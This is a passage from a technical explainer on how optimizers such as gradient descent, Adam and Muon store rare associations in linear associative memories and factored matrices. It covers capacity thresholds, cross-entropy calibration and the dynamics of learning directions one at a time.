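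Sign descent moves all entries of the matrix at the same speed, but each of the N entries for a key eventually oscillates by about η. A smaller η reduces this error but requires more steps, and with the best choice of η the number of steps is proportional to √N. For a vocabulary of 32,000 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give about 5,700 steps for gradient descent and about 200 for sign descent. The paper describes the speedup as a factor of 100 for common vocabulary sizes, as the growth rates suggest, but with the constants included it is closer to 30 here. After Kunstner and Bach fitted one constant per method, the predicted growth agreed with experiments on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with vocabularies of up to 32,000 tokens.

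When a > 1, the number of steps gradient descent needs does not depend on the vocabulary size, and the exponent is 1 − 1/a, as in the cross-entropy model. Sign descent still needs about √N steps and can be slower than gradient descent. This seems to conflict with the result for Muon, which has no factor of √N at any a > 1. The difference is partly due to the loss. A squared loss weights the oscillations of all N entries equally, whereas softmax weights an oscillation in a wrong answer's score by that answer's small probability.

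### Tests in trained networks

Kunstner and colleagues tested whether unequal frequencies produce the gap between Adam and gradient descent. They trained the language model GPT2-Small on Wikipedia text and divided the data into ten equal parts by the frequency of the next token. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses random batches, made little or no progress on the parts with the rarest tokens, while Adam made progress on all ten.

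Image classification normally shows no such gap, so the team created one by modifying MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images for each of ten classes. They added about 10,000 new classes of five images each by copying existing images and placing a barcode in a corner. The new classes made up half of the data. Gradient descent learned the original digits but made almost no progress on the rare classes, while Adam improved on both. On the unmodified digits, both methods brought the loss to zero. With ResNet18, a larger image classifier, SGD and Adam also performed similarly on a uniform subset of ImageNet, but a gap appeared when the kth most common class had a frequency proportional to 1/k.

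Wang and colleagues compared Muon with Adam in a language model with 160 million parameters. They trained some of its matrices with Muon and the others with Adam, and measured the loss on unseen web text after 10,000 steps. In attention, the query and key matrices together act as the attention matrix described earlier, and the value and output matrices together act as the value matrix.

| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss | Share of Muon's full gain |
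|---|---|---|
| None | 3.924 | 0% |
| Query and key | 3.893 | 9% |
| Value and output | 3.764 | 45% |
| Second feed-forward matrix | 3.702 | 62% |
| Value, output and all feed-forward | 3.586 | 94% |
| All | 3.565 | 100% |

The shares overlap, so they don't add up to 100 per cent. The query and key matrices have as many parameters as the value and output matrices but account for much less of the gain. This fits the idea that Muon helps where the network stores associations, although the theory covers only a single matrix, and the value and output matrices act as a product. Muon also made the singular values of the trained matrices more even than Adam did, including in the query and key matrices. Those matrices gained little, so more even singular values alone do not lower the loss.

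In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues tested rare facts directly by training the model on questions about more than 200,000 invented people, who appeared with frequencies that followed a power law. Muon, Adam and SGD with momentum all reached nearly perfect accuracy on the most frequent people. On the rare people, SGD did worst, and Muon learned faster and more evenly than Adam. Using Muon only for the value, output and feed-forward matrices kept most of this advantage, but using it only for the query and key matrices did not.

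The test by Li and colleagues is closest to ordinary pre-training. They trained models of about 100 million parameters on up to ten billion tokens, tried seven learning rates for each amount of data, and kept the best validation loss. The excess loss fell as a power of the amount of data for both Muon and SGD, and faster for Muon. This agrees with the theory, but the comparison did not include Adam. Both methods used the same learning rates, up to 0.008. SGD makes much smaller updates than Muon at the same rate, so its best rate may be higher than any they tried.

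### Does imbalance explain Adam's advantage?

The strongest evidence for the imbalance explanation is that adding imbalance to image data creates the gap. Kunstner and colleagues also found that giving rare classes more weight in the loss improved SGD. This is weaker evidence, because reweighting changes the function that training minimises.

One rival explanation for the gap is gradient noise. Earlier work found that random batches produce more extreme gradients on language than on images, and that methods like Adam tolerate extreme gradients better. But Kunstner and colleagues show, for the digits and for a linear model, that the gap also appears when every step uses the full dataset, so noise can't be its main cause. They did not measure how noise and imbalance interact. Batches could still matter in practice, since a rare token is missing from most of them.

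Curvature is harder to separate from imbalance. The curvature explanation is that Adam helps because weights with small gradients also have low curvature, so dividing by the size of the gradient gives each weight a suitable step. Kunstner and colleagues show that imbalance can produce this pattern. At the start, the curvature of a softmax model is the same for all answers. Once the model assigns probability q to the correct answer of class k, the gradient for that class is proportional to (1 − q)p_k and the curvature to q(1 − q)p_k. Both contain the class frequency p_k, so they rise and fall together across classes. In this account, imbalance slows gradient descent through its effect on curvature.

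Unequal answer frequencies slow gradient descent only when they make some input directions occur more often than others. Kunstner and colleagues note that if all examples are orthogonal to each other, gradient descent learns all classes equally fast, however unequal the classes are. In the associative memory, if each of 5,000 images of a digit is a separate key, each key is as frequent as an image from a class of five, so its margin grows at the same speed. In the single-matrix model each answer has one key, so an answer and its key are equally frequent, but in a network the relation between answer and input frequencies depends on how much the inputs for the same answer overlap.

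Kunstner and colleagues do not consider class imbalance the only reason for Adam's advantage. They also point to depth, rare tokens in the input embeddings, and a simplified transformer that shows many of the same training difficulties on a regression task, which has no classes. Their experiments show that heavy-tailed frequencies can produce a large advantage for Adam, but none measures how much of that advantage in a language model would disappear if its tokens were equally common.

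## More associations than dimensions

N keys in d dimensions can all be orthogonal only if N is at most d. A language model stores far more facts than it has dimensions, so many of its keys must overlap, and each write then disturbs other associations. An association can be missing from a weight matrix because gradient descent has not yet learned it, or because no matrix of that size can store it along with all the others.

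W can still have room for more associations when N > d. Recall depends only on differences between scores, so with M possible answers W has at most (M − 1)d useful parameters. The matrix fills up quickly when M is 2, because only d parameters are useful, but almost all d² entries can help when every key has its own answer.

### Three keys in a plane

Cabannes and colleagues study the smallest overfull memory, with d = 2 and two answers. An example that can be checked by hand has three keys of length 1:

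```
e_1 = (1, 0)         frequency 0.4     answer A
e_2 = (0.8, −0.6)    frequency 0.3     answer B
e_3 = (0.8,  0.6)    frequency 0.3     answer B
```

The score of A minus the score of B for key x is wᵀe_x, where w = Wᵀ(u_A − u_B) is a two-dimensional vector. Since e_2 + e_3 = 1.6 e_1, a matrix that returns B for both keys 2 and 3 must also return B for key 1, so every matrix gets at least one key wrong. The best matrices get only key 2 or only key 3 wrong, which leaves 70 per cent of the data correct.

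Minimising the cross-entropy loss gives a different result. At W = 0, key 1 pulls w along the first axis with a strength proportional to 0.4. Keys 2 and 3 pull the other way with a combined strength of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and their pulls along the second axis cancel. The loss is lowest at w = (−0.20, 0), where the most frequent key is wrong:

| w | Margin, key 1 | Margin, key 2 | Margin, key 3 | Data correct | Loss |
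|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.20, 0), the minimizer | −0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 60% | 0.689 |
| (0.3, 1) | 0.30 | 0.36 | −0.84 | 70% | 0.740 |

No matrix that gets key 1 right has a loss below log 2 = 0.693. Training to convergence therefore gives worse recall than is possible. The error rate depends only on the sign of each margin, but the loss on a wrong answer keeps growing with the size of the mistake. The second matrix gets more data right, but its large error on key 3 adds more to the loss than its two correct answers, which have small margins, take away.

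Cabannes and colleagues say that the cross-entropy loss is not calibrated for the model, meaning that the matrix with the lowest loss need not have the fewest errors. They measure the gap by the excess error, the error rate of the loss minimizer minus the lowest error rate that any matrix achieves. The excess error is 0.27 in their example with N = 3 and 0.22 in one with N = 30. They write that such cases become the norm when N is much larger than d, but they support this with examples and do not count how often it happens.

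If there are two answers and keys have length 1, a key that makes up more than two-thirds of the data cannot be lost in this way. At the minimizer the pulls of all keys cancel, and the pull of key x is its frequency p(x) times its residual. A key that gets the wrong answer has a residual of at least one half, so its pull is at least p(x)/2. The pulls of the other keys add up to at most 1 − p(x), so they can cancel it only if p(x) is at most two-thirds.

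A matrix can also lose stored associations late in training. In a run of stochastic gradient descent by Cabannes and colleagues, with a learning rate of 0.1 and about 1,000 steps, frequent associations dominated the updates at first, and W stored them well. As their residuals shrank, rare associations began to dominate, and W drifted to a point with more errors. The data distribution stayed the same throughout, so this differs from the forgetting that follows a change of training data.

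Another experiment used five tokens with random embeddings, each with its own answer. The frequency of the i-th token was proportional to 1/i, falling from 44 to 9 per cent. Margins rose faster with d = 10 than with d = 5, because random vectors overlap less in higher dimensions. With d = 3, the matrix favoured the most frequent associations and did not learn all five. Cabannes and colleagues attribute this to a lack of capacity, but their plots cover only a few dozen steps, so they cannot show whether the rare associations would have appeared later.

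### Signal and interference after one step

In high dimensions, overlaps between random vectors are small, and a matrix can hold many more than d associations. Kim and colleagues analyse how many associations one training step recovers. They draw all keys and answers independently at random, with lengths close to 1, and give item i a frequency p_i proportional to i^(−a), with a > 1.

The first gradient step from zero writes approximately the sum of p_i u_i e_iᵀ. Leaving out the learning rate, the scores for key i are then

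```
its own answer:         p_i
the answer of item j:   p_j (e_jᵀe_i) + p_i (u_jᵀu_i) + many smaller terms
```

The first line is the signal, and the second is the interference. The overlap e_jᵀe_i is about 1/√d in size. The most dangerous rivals of a rare item are the answers of the most frequent items, because p_j is largest for them. Item i therefore wins only if p_i is larger than about p_1/√d, which gives

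```
i^(−a) > d^(−1/2),   or   i < d^(1/(2a))
```

For d = 1,024 and a = 1.5, this is about 10 items. The key of any other item typically returns the answer of a very frequent item whose key happens to overlap with it. A larger learning rate doesn't help, because it scales the signal and the interference equally. With orthogonal keys, a single large step stores every item.

Muon changes this balance by evening out the singular values. Kim and colleagues analyse a smoothed version that replaces each singular value s of the gradient by s/√(s² + λ²), with λ of about d^(−a). This is also roughly the size of a typical singular value. The few large ones, which come from the most frequent items, rise only to about 1, while those well below λ grow by a factor of about d^a. The signal for item i becomes p_i d^a, up to a maximum of about 1, and the interference stays near 1/√d whichever rival it comes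 from. Item i now wins if

```
i^(−a) d^a > d^(−1/2),   or   i < d^(1 + 1/(2a))
```

One Muon step stores d times as many items as one gradient step. For d = 1,024 and a = 1.5, Muon stores about 10,000 items, or ten times the number of dimensions. The gain in accuracy is smaller than these counts suggest, because the ten or so items that gradient descent stores are also the most common. The items it misses make up only about 24 per cent of the data, and those that Muon misses make up less than 1 per cent.

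Both formulas ignore constants and logarithms, and for Muon the logarithms are large. The proved bound contains a factor (log d)^(−2−5/a), which is about 1/30,000 in this example and would cancel the advantage unless the unspecified constant were large enough to offset it. The proof also assumes a vocabulary of at least about d^(2a+2), or 10¹⁵ tokens here, although Kim and colleagues note that a simpler loss removes this condition. The evidence for ordinary matrix sizes therefore comes from their simulations. With N = 100,000, they varied d and a, repeated each run 16 times, and measured how the number of recovered items grew with d. The fitted exponents agreed with both formulas.

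One step of Newton's method, which uses the full curvature of the loss, recovers as many items as one step of Muon, up to logarithmic factors. This match depends on the embeddings being spread evenly over all directions. When Kim and colleagues made the key embeddings uneven, Muon's capacity fell while Newton's did not. The embeddings of trained language models are uneven, so the result for even embeddings probably overstates how many items one Muon step can recover in practice.

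A more refined rule for rescaling the singular values would not help much. Kim and colleagues argue, without a full proof, that one step can recover at most about d^(1+1/(2a)) items under any rule that rescales each singular value separately and enlarges small ones by at least as large a factor as large ones. This limit applies to Muon with exact orthogonalization.

### Batch size

A batch of B examples rarely contains an item with a frequency below 1/B, so one step can reliably learn only about B^(1/a) items, whichever optimizer applies it. The number recovered is the smaller of this limit and the optimizer's own. Setting the two equal gives the critical batch size, beyond which more data per step brings no further gain:

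| | Items recovered in one step | Critical batch size | Critical batch size for d = 1,024, a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | d^(1/(2a)) | √d | 32 |
| Muon | d^(1+1/(2a)) | d^(a+1/2) | about 1 million |

With batches of 32, Muon and gradient descent would each learn about ten items. With batches of 1,000, Muon would learn about 100, while gradient descent would still learn about ten. In simulations with a = 1.5, the two performed alike up to batches of roughly 100, and only Muon kept improving at larger sizes. This could help explain why Muon tends to outperform other optimizers most clearly at large batch sizes.

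The prediction did not hold for a small transformer that Kim and colleagues trained to copy tokens from earlier in the text. Muon was the most accurate method, but it reached near-perfect accuracy at a smaller batch size than SGD and AdamW, so it stopped benefiting from larger batches earlier. They suggest that the number of items seen per batch was not the main bottleneck in this task, but do not explain the difference.

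### Later steps

After the first step, the learned items have small residuals, so the next gradient comes mostly from the items not yet learned. To analyze this over many steps, Kim and colleagues use a thresholded gradient. They assume that after step t the D most frequent items are learned perfectly and the others not at all, and they leave the learned items out of the next gradient.

Under gradient descent, a missing item i then faces interference from two sources. The most frequent item still missing contributes about D^(−a)/√d. The many other missing items contribute small random terms that together come to about D^(1/2−a)/d. The signal i^(−a) must exceed both, so the next step can reach only as far as the smaller of these two numbers:

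```
D × d^(1/(2a))                 (limit from the most frequent missing item)
d^(1/a) × D^(1 − 1/(2a))       (limit from all missing items together)
```

The first limit applies while D is below d, and the second applies after that. Muon amplifies the many small singular values far more than the few large ones, so the most frequent missing items no longer drown out the rest, and only the second limit affects it. For a = 1.5, the number of items recovered is d raised to these powers:

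| Step | Gradient descent | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.87 |
| Limit | 2 | 2 |

Gradient descent is exactly three steps behind Muon here, and both approach about d² items at the same rate. In general, the delay is about 2a steps. Muon's advantage is therefore largest early in training.

The gradient descent column assumes the best possible learning rate at every step. This rate has to grow as the missing items become rarer, and for d = 1,024 it rises 32-fold at each of the second, third and fourth steps. Kim and colleagues found this schedule numerically unstable, especially for large a. With a constant learning rate, gradient descent falls much further behind, as it does when there are enough dimensions for all keys to be orthogonal.

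The thresholded gradient is an approximation, because in real training many items are partly learned at any moment. Kim and colleagues conjecture that the same result holds for the exact Muon updates. They tested this by running Muon on the full loss with N = 250,000. The number of recovered items grew with d roughly as predicted, except when a was small and there were many steps, and approached d² scaling in runs of up to 500 steps. In a separate run with a = 1.5, gradient descent with the growing learning rate eventually caught up with Muon.

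A small batch is also less of a limit over many steps, because each batch brings new items. After T steps, at most about (TB)^(1/a) items have appeared. Kim and colleagues ran Muon for 20 steps with batches of 2,048 to 65,536 examples. Runs with smaller batches stayed close to this maximum, while those with larger batches fell below it and so used their data less efficiently.

### The largest number that any matrix can hold

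The figure of d² leaves out a logarithm that matters at realistic sizes. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, prove that for random keys and answers, recalling all N associations requires

```
d² > 2 N log N
```

When d and N are large, a suitable matrix almost certainly exists just above this threshold, and almost certainly none exists just below it. The result covers every matrix W, however it was trained. A rough comparison of wrong and correct answers' scores gives the formula. For a given key, each wrong answer has a random score with a typical size of about √N/d, as in the plain sum of outer products. The largest of N such scores is about √(2 log N) times as large, and it must stay below the correct answer's score of about 1.

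The proof that no matrix works below the threshold generalises the example with three keys. A matrix W recalls everything only if

```
(u_f(x) − u_y)ᵀ W e_x > 0
```

for every key x and wrong answer y. If some positive multiples of the matrices (u_f(x) − u_y) e_xᵀ add up to zero, the same multiples of these numbers also add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. In the plane, the multiples are 1.6 for key 1 and 1 for each of the other two keys. Barnfield and colleagues show that below the threshold such a combination almost always exists.

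For d = 1,024, the formula gives a capacity of about 49,000 associations, far below d² ≈ 1 million. It somewhat underestimates the capacity at finite sizes. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a corrected requirement, d² > N(2 log N − 3 log log N), which raises the estimate to about 70,000. In simulations at seven matrix sizes, the fitted coefficient of the log log N term was −2.97, close to the predicted −3.

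Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, found the same threshold with a different method. They replaced the original problem with a simpler one in which each key competes with its own independent set of wrong answers, gave numerical and analytical evidence that the two are equivalent, and calculated the capacity of the simpler problem using methods from statistical physics. They also extended the calculation to a product of two matrices.

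Cabannes and colleagues put the capacity of the best matrix at about d associations, similar to that of a Hopfield network, a classic memory model that must reproduce stored patterns of numbers. The memory studied here has an easier task, because it only has to pick the right answer from a fixed list.

The plain sum of outer products can store fewer associations than the best matrix. Barnfield and colleagues show that it needs d² > 8 N log N, which allows only about 14,000 associations for d = 1,024. Between this threshold and the best matrix's, the plain sum fails on only a small minority of keys. To prove that a better matrix exists, they reserve a few of the dimensions for corrections to the keys with low margins. Later steps of gradient descent make similar corrections without reserving dimensions, because the residuals are largest for the associations that are still wrong.

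### What the threshold implies for the choice of loss

The mismatch between cross-entropy and accuracy occurs only when no matrix can recall everything. Suppose a perfect matrix exists, one that recalls every association with a positive margin. Scaling it up enough brings its loss as close to zero as we like. A matrix that gets key x wrong gives the correct answer a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least p(x) log 2. Once training reduces the loss below this value for the rarest key, every answer is right. Barnfield and colleagues use the same argument to show that cross-entropy with a vanishing L2 penalty finds a perfect matrix whenever one exists.

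The guarantee can take a long time to apply. If the rarest key makes up a millionth of the data, the loss has to fall below about 0.0000007 before it alone guarantees that the model gets this key right, although the model may learn the key much earlier.

Above the threshold, another loss can be more useful if the memory's output is not the final answer. Cross-entropy compares the correct score with a smoothed maximum of the wrong ones, and the largest wrong score produces the logarithm in the capacity formula. Barnfield and colleagues propose comparing the correct score with the average of the highest-scoring fraction r of wrong answers instead. If the correct answer beats this average, it is among the top fraction r of candidates, and later layers could then choose among these candidates.

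With this criterion, the number of associations can be a fixed multiple of d², about 0.12 for r = 1 per cent and 0.29 for r = 15 per cent. For d = 1,024 and r = 1 per cent, this is about 129,000 associations, roughly two to three times the limit for exact recall. However, the memory only narrows the answer down to about 1,300 candidates, and it may fail to do even that for a vanishing fraction of keys. In simulations with d = 400, the transition occurred close to the predicted line.

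The theory assumes that all associations are equally frequent, so it doesn't predict which ones a matrix loses when their frequencies differ. Barnfield and colleagues did not test the new loss inside a language model. A list of 1,300 candidates is of little use in a layer that produces the final answer, so cross-entropy remains the natural choice there.

### When rare associations are late and when they are lost

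If a perfect matrix exists and nothing limits the size of the weights, gradient descent with a small enough learning rate brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so it eventually learns even the rarest association in the data. The thousands of items that one gradient step misses at d = 1,024 can be among those it learns later, as can rare items that have not yet appeared in any batch.

If no perfect matrix exists, some associations stay wrong however long training lasts. Rare ones are the most likely to stay wrong, because a key's pull on the matrix is at most a constant times its frequency (for keys of length 1 and two orthonormal answers). But several rarer keys that pull in the same direction can outweigh a more frequent one, as they do in the plane. The loss determines the minimum, so a different optimizer that converges to the same minimum gets the same associations wrong. Only a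 larger matrix, different embeddings or a different loss can change which associations the matrix gets right.

L2 regularization can make a loss permanent even when there is room. Take the two keys with overlap ρ = 0.95 and frequencies 0.75 and 0.25, which gradient descent without a penalty always learns in the end. Under a penalty of (λ/2)‖W‖², the rare key's margin settles at

```
m_2 = (2/λ) (p_2 r_2 − ρ p_1 r_1)
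```

where r_1 and r_2 are the residuals. For λ above about 0.017 this margin is negative. The matrix then returns the common key's answer for both keys, although a matrix of the same size could store both associations.

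## A memory factored into two matrices

So far, gradient descent has changed the entries of W directly. In an attention layer, the memory is a product W = AB. The value matrix B, with k rows and d columns, shrinks the input to a shorter vector, and the output matrix A, with d rows and k columns, expands the result back to d numbers. If k is at least d, the product can equal any matrix W, so factoring doesn't limit what the memory can store. But it does change how W evolves during gradient descent, and under cross-entropy it also changes which matrix W moves toward.

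### One growth equation per direction

The route is easiest to follow with a squared loss, half the sum of the squared differences between AB and a fixed target matrix M. Each singular value σ of M is the strength of one direction of the target. Suppose that A and B already line up with these directions. Each direction then has one number a in A and one number b in B, and the product holds it at strength s = ab:

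```
loss for one direction = ½ (σ − ab)²
da/dt = b (σ − s)
db/dt = a (σ − s)
ds/dt = b da/dt + a db/dt = (a² + b²)(σ − s)
```

If the two factors start equal, they stay equal, so a² + b² = 2s and

```
ds/dt = 2 s (σ − s)
s(t)  = σ / (1 + (σ/s₀ − 1) exp(−2σt))
```

where s₀ is the starting strength. A single matrix trained on the same loss follows ds/dt = σ − s. Factorization adds the factor 2s because the gradient for A has to pass through B, and the gradient for B through A. When both are small, both gradients are small, however large the error is. The strength s therefore grows almost exponentially, at rate 2σ, until it gets close to its target.

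A direction reaches half its target strength at time log(σ/s₀ − 1)/(2σ). For three directions with strengths 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the times are:

| Target strength | Half-learned, single matrix from zero | Half-learned, product from s₀ = 0.001 | Rise from 10% to 90%, product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 23.0 | 22.0 |

In an associative memory with orthonormal keys and answers and a frequency-weighted squared loss, every association has a target strength of 1 and is learned at a speed set by its key's frequency p. The learned strength s follows ds/dt = p(1 − s) in a single matrix and ds/dt = 2ps(1 − s) in a product of two matrices. In both cases, a key of frequency 0.1 takes six times as long to reach half strength as a key of frequency 0.6. But the product learns the two associations nearly one after the other. When the common key reaches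 99 per cent of its target strength, the rare key is at 54 per cent in the single matrix and 0.7 per cent in the product, if the product starts from a strength of 0.001.

### Plateaus and growing rank

The same three directions, followed over time, give:

| Time | s for σ = 0.6 | s for σ = 0.3 | s for σ = 0.1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.229 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.208 |
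| 8 | 0.577 | 0.087 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| 15 | 0.600 | 0.289 | 0.017 | 0.0035 |
| 30 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.080 | 0.0002 |

The loss falls by 9 per cent in the first three units of time and by 87 per cent in the next five. The product of the two matrices is close to a rank-one matrix at time 8 and close to a rank-two matrix at time 15.

The flat stretches occur near saddle points, where the gradient is zero although the loss could still fall. These include A = B = 0 and any point where the product matches the strongest directions exactly and is zero in the others. In the missing directions, each factor's gradient is scaled by the other factor, which is near zero, so progress is slow until the next direction has grown from its tiny starting value.

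With s₀ = 0.001, the steps partly overlap. With s₀ = 10⁻⁹, the three directions reach half strength at times 16.8, 32.5 and 92.1, while each rise takes as long as before. The loss is almost flat between the rises, for about 10 and 45 units of time, so its curve looks like a staircase.

Rhee, Simon and Karkada (*Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, 2026) credit Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2014) with the S-shaped growth curves, and Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) with the account in which training moves from one low-rank saddle to the next. Both papers study deep linear networks, which are products of matrices with no non-linear function in between.

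### What the staircase depends on

The order appears only if the starting values are small compared with the target. If every direction starts at 0.05, the two strongest reach half strength at times 2.0 and 2.7, but the weakest is already at half strength at the start, so the order mostly disappears.

A small initial product produces plateaus only if the two factors also start at a similar size. Both a² and b² change at the rate 2s(σ − s), so gradient flow keeps their difference a² − b² constant. Suppose a starts at 1 and b at 0.001. The product still starts at 0.001, but a² + b² is now about 1, so ds/dt is close to σ − s. All three directions reach half strength between times 0.65 and 0.69, as in a single matrix.

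The alignment with the target that the derivation assumed mostly develops during training when both matrices start small. Early on, AB is negligible next to M, and the equations reduce to da/dt = σb and db/dt = σa. The sum a + b then grows as exp(σt) and the difference a − b shrinks as exp(−σt). The directions with the largest σ outgrow the rest, and a and b become nearly equal, while the loss has barely changed. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) named this phase silent alignment.

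The inner dimension k matters only when it is smaller than the rank of the target. The product can then represent only k directions, and gradient descent from a small initialization learns the k directions of the target with the largest singular values.

Attention layers are more complicated, because the product also depends on which earlier tokens the layer draws on. *Transformers Learn Through Gradual Rank Increase* (Boix-Adsera, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) argues that transformers also gain rank in steps. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) builds on earlier work to prove this for a much simpler model, a single attention layer without softmax whose heads each have rank one, trained to fit a linear rule from examples in its input. Starting from small weights, gradient flow switches on one head at a time while the others stay near zero. Like the derivation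 above, the proof assumes that the weights already line up with the data.

### Cross-entropy changes the destination

Under squared loss, the staircase affects only the path. If k is large enough, the product ends at M, as a single matrix does. Cross-entropy has no finite end point when each key has one answer, so the path and the limit both matter.

Near the start of training, the negative gradient at W = 0 takes the place of M. For three orthonormal keys with frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, each with its own orthonormal answer, this matrix has only two non-zero singular values, 0.51 and 0.22. The stronger direction grows first. A memory made of this direction alone gives the right answer for keys 1 and 2 but returns answer 2 for key 3. A rank-one matrix computes each score as the product of one number for the answer and one for the key, so the sign of the key's number decides which of two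 answers scores highest. Since a rank-one memory can return at most two different answers, the third association can't be stored until the next direction grows.

Late in training, a single matrix approaches the max-margin solution for the Frobenius norm. When W is a product of two matrices A and B, gradient descent instead limits ‖A‖² + ‖B‖². If the factors contribute a and b to a direction of strength s = ab, then a² + b² is at least 2s, with equality when a = b. The minimum of ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² for a given W is therefore twice its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values.

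Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, prove this for the output and value matrices of a one-layer attention model with fixed attention weights. As training continues, the direction of the weights approaches a point that meets the first-order conditions for minimizing the nuclear norm while keeping all margins at least 1. This point may not be the optimum, whereas the result for a single matrix guarantees the optimum. The theorem requires a small learning rate, a large enough inner dimension and a loss that falls below 1 at some point.

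For orthonormal keys that each have their own answer, the change of norm makes no difference, just as with the spectral norm. The Frobenius and nuclear norms disagree when associations share structure. Consider a 2-by-2 table with three entries that training fixes at 1 and one that no example constrains:

```
           Alice   Raul
Paris        1       1
French       1       x
```

The Frobenius norm is smallest when the blank entry x is 0. The nuclear norm is √((x − 1)² + 4) for x below 1 and 1 + x above it, so it is smallest at x = 1, where the table has rank one. Gradient descent leaves the blank at 0 when it trains a single matrix, but tends to fill it in when the matrix is factored.

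Huang and colleagues tested this with 80 invented subjects in 20 groups of four. Each group shared one fact, such as a city, and one implication, such as a language. Training included the fact for every subject but the implication for only one subject per group. The factored and single-matrix models both reached zero training loss, but only the factored one predicted the missing implications. According to their second theorem, the factored solution gives the missing implications a margin of at least √(1/3) ≈ 0.58, compared with a margin of at least 1 for trained associations. The single matrix gives them a margin of exactly zero over the other possible implications.

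The same bias produces false associations when the pattern is accidental. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five language models of seven to nine billion parameters on facts about invented people. They paired five facts with five implications, and the training data showed both for 20 per cent of the people. For the remaining people, they measured where each model ranked the correct implication among all the candidates, with 0 as the best rank. The average rank was between 0 and 0.13 for real pairs of cities and languages. For arbitrary pairs, such as sports and music, it was below 2 in 17 of 20 cases. A model that had learned only which five answers fit the question would average 2, so in most cases the models had learned some of the arbitrary link, though in several only weakly. The experiment shows the behaviour but does not establish that the nuclear norm causes it, because these networks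 are very different from the one-layer model in the theory and their pretraining had already linked the real pairs.

Much of the theory of transformer training merges the output and value matrices into one, because this doesn't change what the model can express. Huang and colleagues warn that it does change what the model learns. Predictions from the merged model may still hold for keys covered in training but fail for untrained combinations.

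### Optimizers that learn all directions together

Muon removes the queue. Rhee and colleagues analyse a version without momentum and with exact orthogonalization. Once the factors line up with the target, the gradients for a and b in each direction lose their size and keep only their sign, so both grow by η per step until s passes σ. Measuring time as the number of steps times η,

```
a = b = √s₀ + t
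s = (√s₀ + t)²
```

Starting from s₀ = 0.001, the directions with strengths 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 reach half their targets at times 0.52, 0.36 and 0.19. This is the reverse of the order under gradient descent, because all directions grow at the same speed and the weakest has the least distance to cover. Only the order can be compared with gradient descent, not the times, because the same η means a different amount of movement.

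Muon also has no learning rate at which it diverges on this problem. Gradient descent needs η below 1/σ because the sharpness at the minimum is 2σ for the strongest direction, and this limit makes the weak directions learn slowly. Muon's steps have a fixed size, so it overshoots and oscillates around the target rather than diverging. Halving the learning rate at every step once the product is near the target makes it converge quickly. Rhee and colleagues support their account of the alignment phase with simple models and simulations rather than a full proof. They find that when the inner dimension is small, alignment slows as the strengths of the target directions become more similar.

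In the matrix factorization experiments of *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026), the weaker directions stayed near their starting values longest under gradient descent and for considerably less time under Adam. Muon moved all directions at nearly the same rate until each came close to its own target.

*From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) shows that, for products of matrices trained on random batches, Muon learns directions in parallel when the batches are large and one after another when they are small. Orthogonalization discards the size of a signal only if the signal is clear. When noise dominates the gradient, a weak signal makes the update point in its direction only slightly more often than in the opposite one, so the average update again depends on the signal's strength. Muon then favours low-rank solutions early in training and depends on the scale of the initial weights, as it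 does not when the signal is clear.

### When the order of learning is useful

When the facts are unrelated, learning the strongest directions first only delays the weaker ones, and Muon does better on rare associations because it removes this delay. Learning in this order can help when the strongest directions carry structure that many examples share.

Dragutinović and colleagues built a task of this kind with seven input domains and seven output domains. Each input domain has four vectors that stand for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network has to map each number to the same output vector whatever the domains. Every domain has its own input or output matrix, and all of them share one 64-by-64 matrix in the middle. They trained the network on 14 of the 49 pairs of input and output domains. SGD learned the common rule and gave correct outputs for the other 35 pairs too. Muon without momentum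 fitted the training pairs perfectly but failed on most of the others. The shared matrix had a rank of about 4 after SGD, which is all the rule requires, and a much higher effective rank after Muon without momentum.

The growth equation suggests a reason. All the training combinations contribute to the common rule, so its directions are the strongest. Gradient descent learns them first, and once they fit the data, no error remains to make the other directions grow. An optimizer that grows every direction at once reaches zero loss with many of them in use.

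A second task used a two-layer transformer with softmax attention and full Muon. The model was trained on sequences that count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, then tested on steps of −2. SGD did almost as well on steps of −2 as on steps of 2, while Muon did poorly on −2. These are toy problems with a deliberate gap in the training data. Dragutinović and colleagues can't show whether Muon has the same weakness at scale because, they note, nobody yet knows how to train large language models with plain SGD.

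To test misleading features, they added a single bright pixel to images of handwritten digits, at a position that revealed the digit. Muon began to use the pixel earlier than SGD, which relied on the digit's shape for longer, so SGD was more accurate on images without the pixel. When they made the pixel brighter, Muon was more accurate on these images, because the pixel had become the strongest feature and SGD favors strong features.

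Li, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns Facts Better*, see no conflict between these results and Muon's success at factual recall. A recall test draws its questions from the training distribution, and answering them requires every association, including the weak ones. In the domain task, ignoring weak directions helps because the test combinations never occur in training.

### When the embeddings are trained too

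If the embeddings also learn, the score u_yᵀ W e_x is an entry in a product of three learned matrices. Most of the theory fixes the embeddings, which hides this factorization. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan et al., 2025) argues that this hides something essential. In the outer-product picture, W stores the associations between embeddings that are just arbitrary labels. In what the paper calls geometric memory, the embeddings themselves store the associations, and two tokens score highly together if their vectors point the same way.

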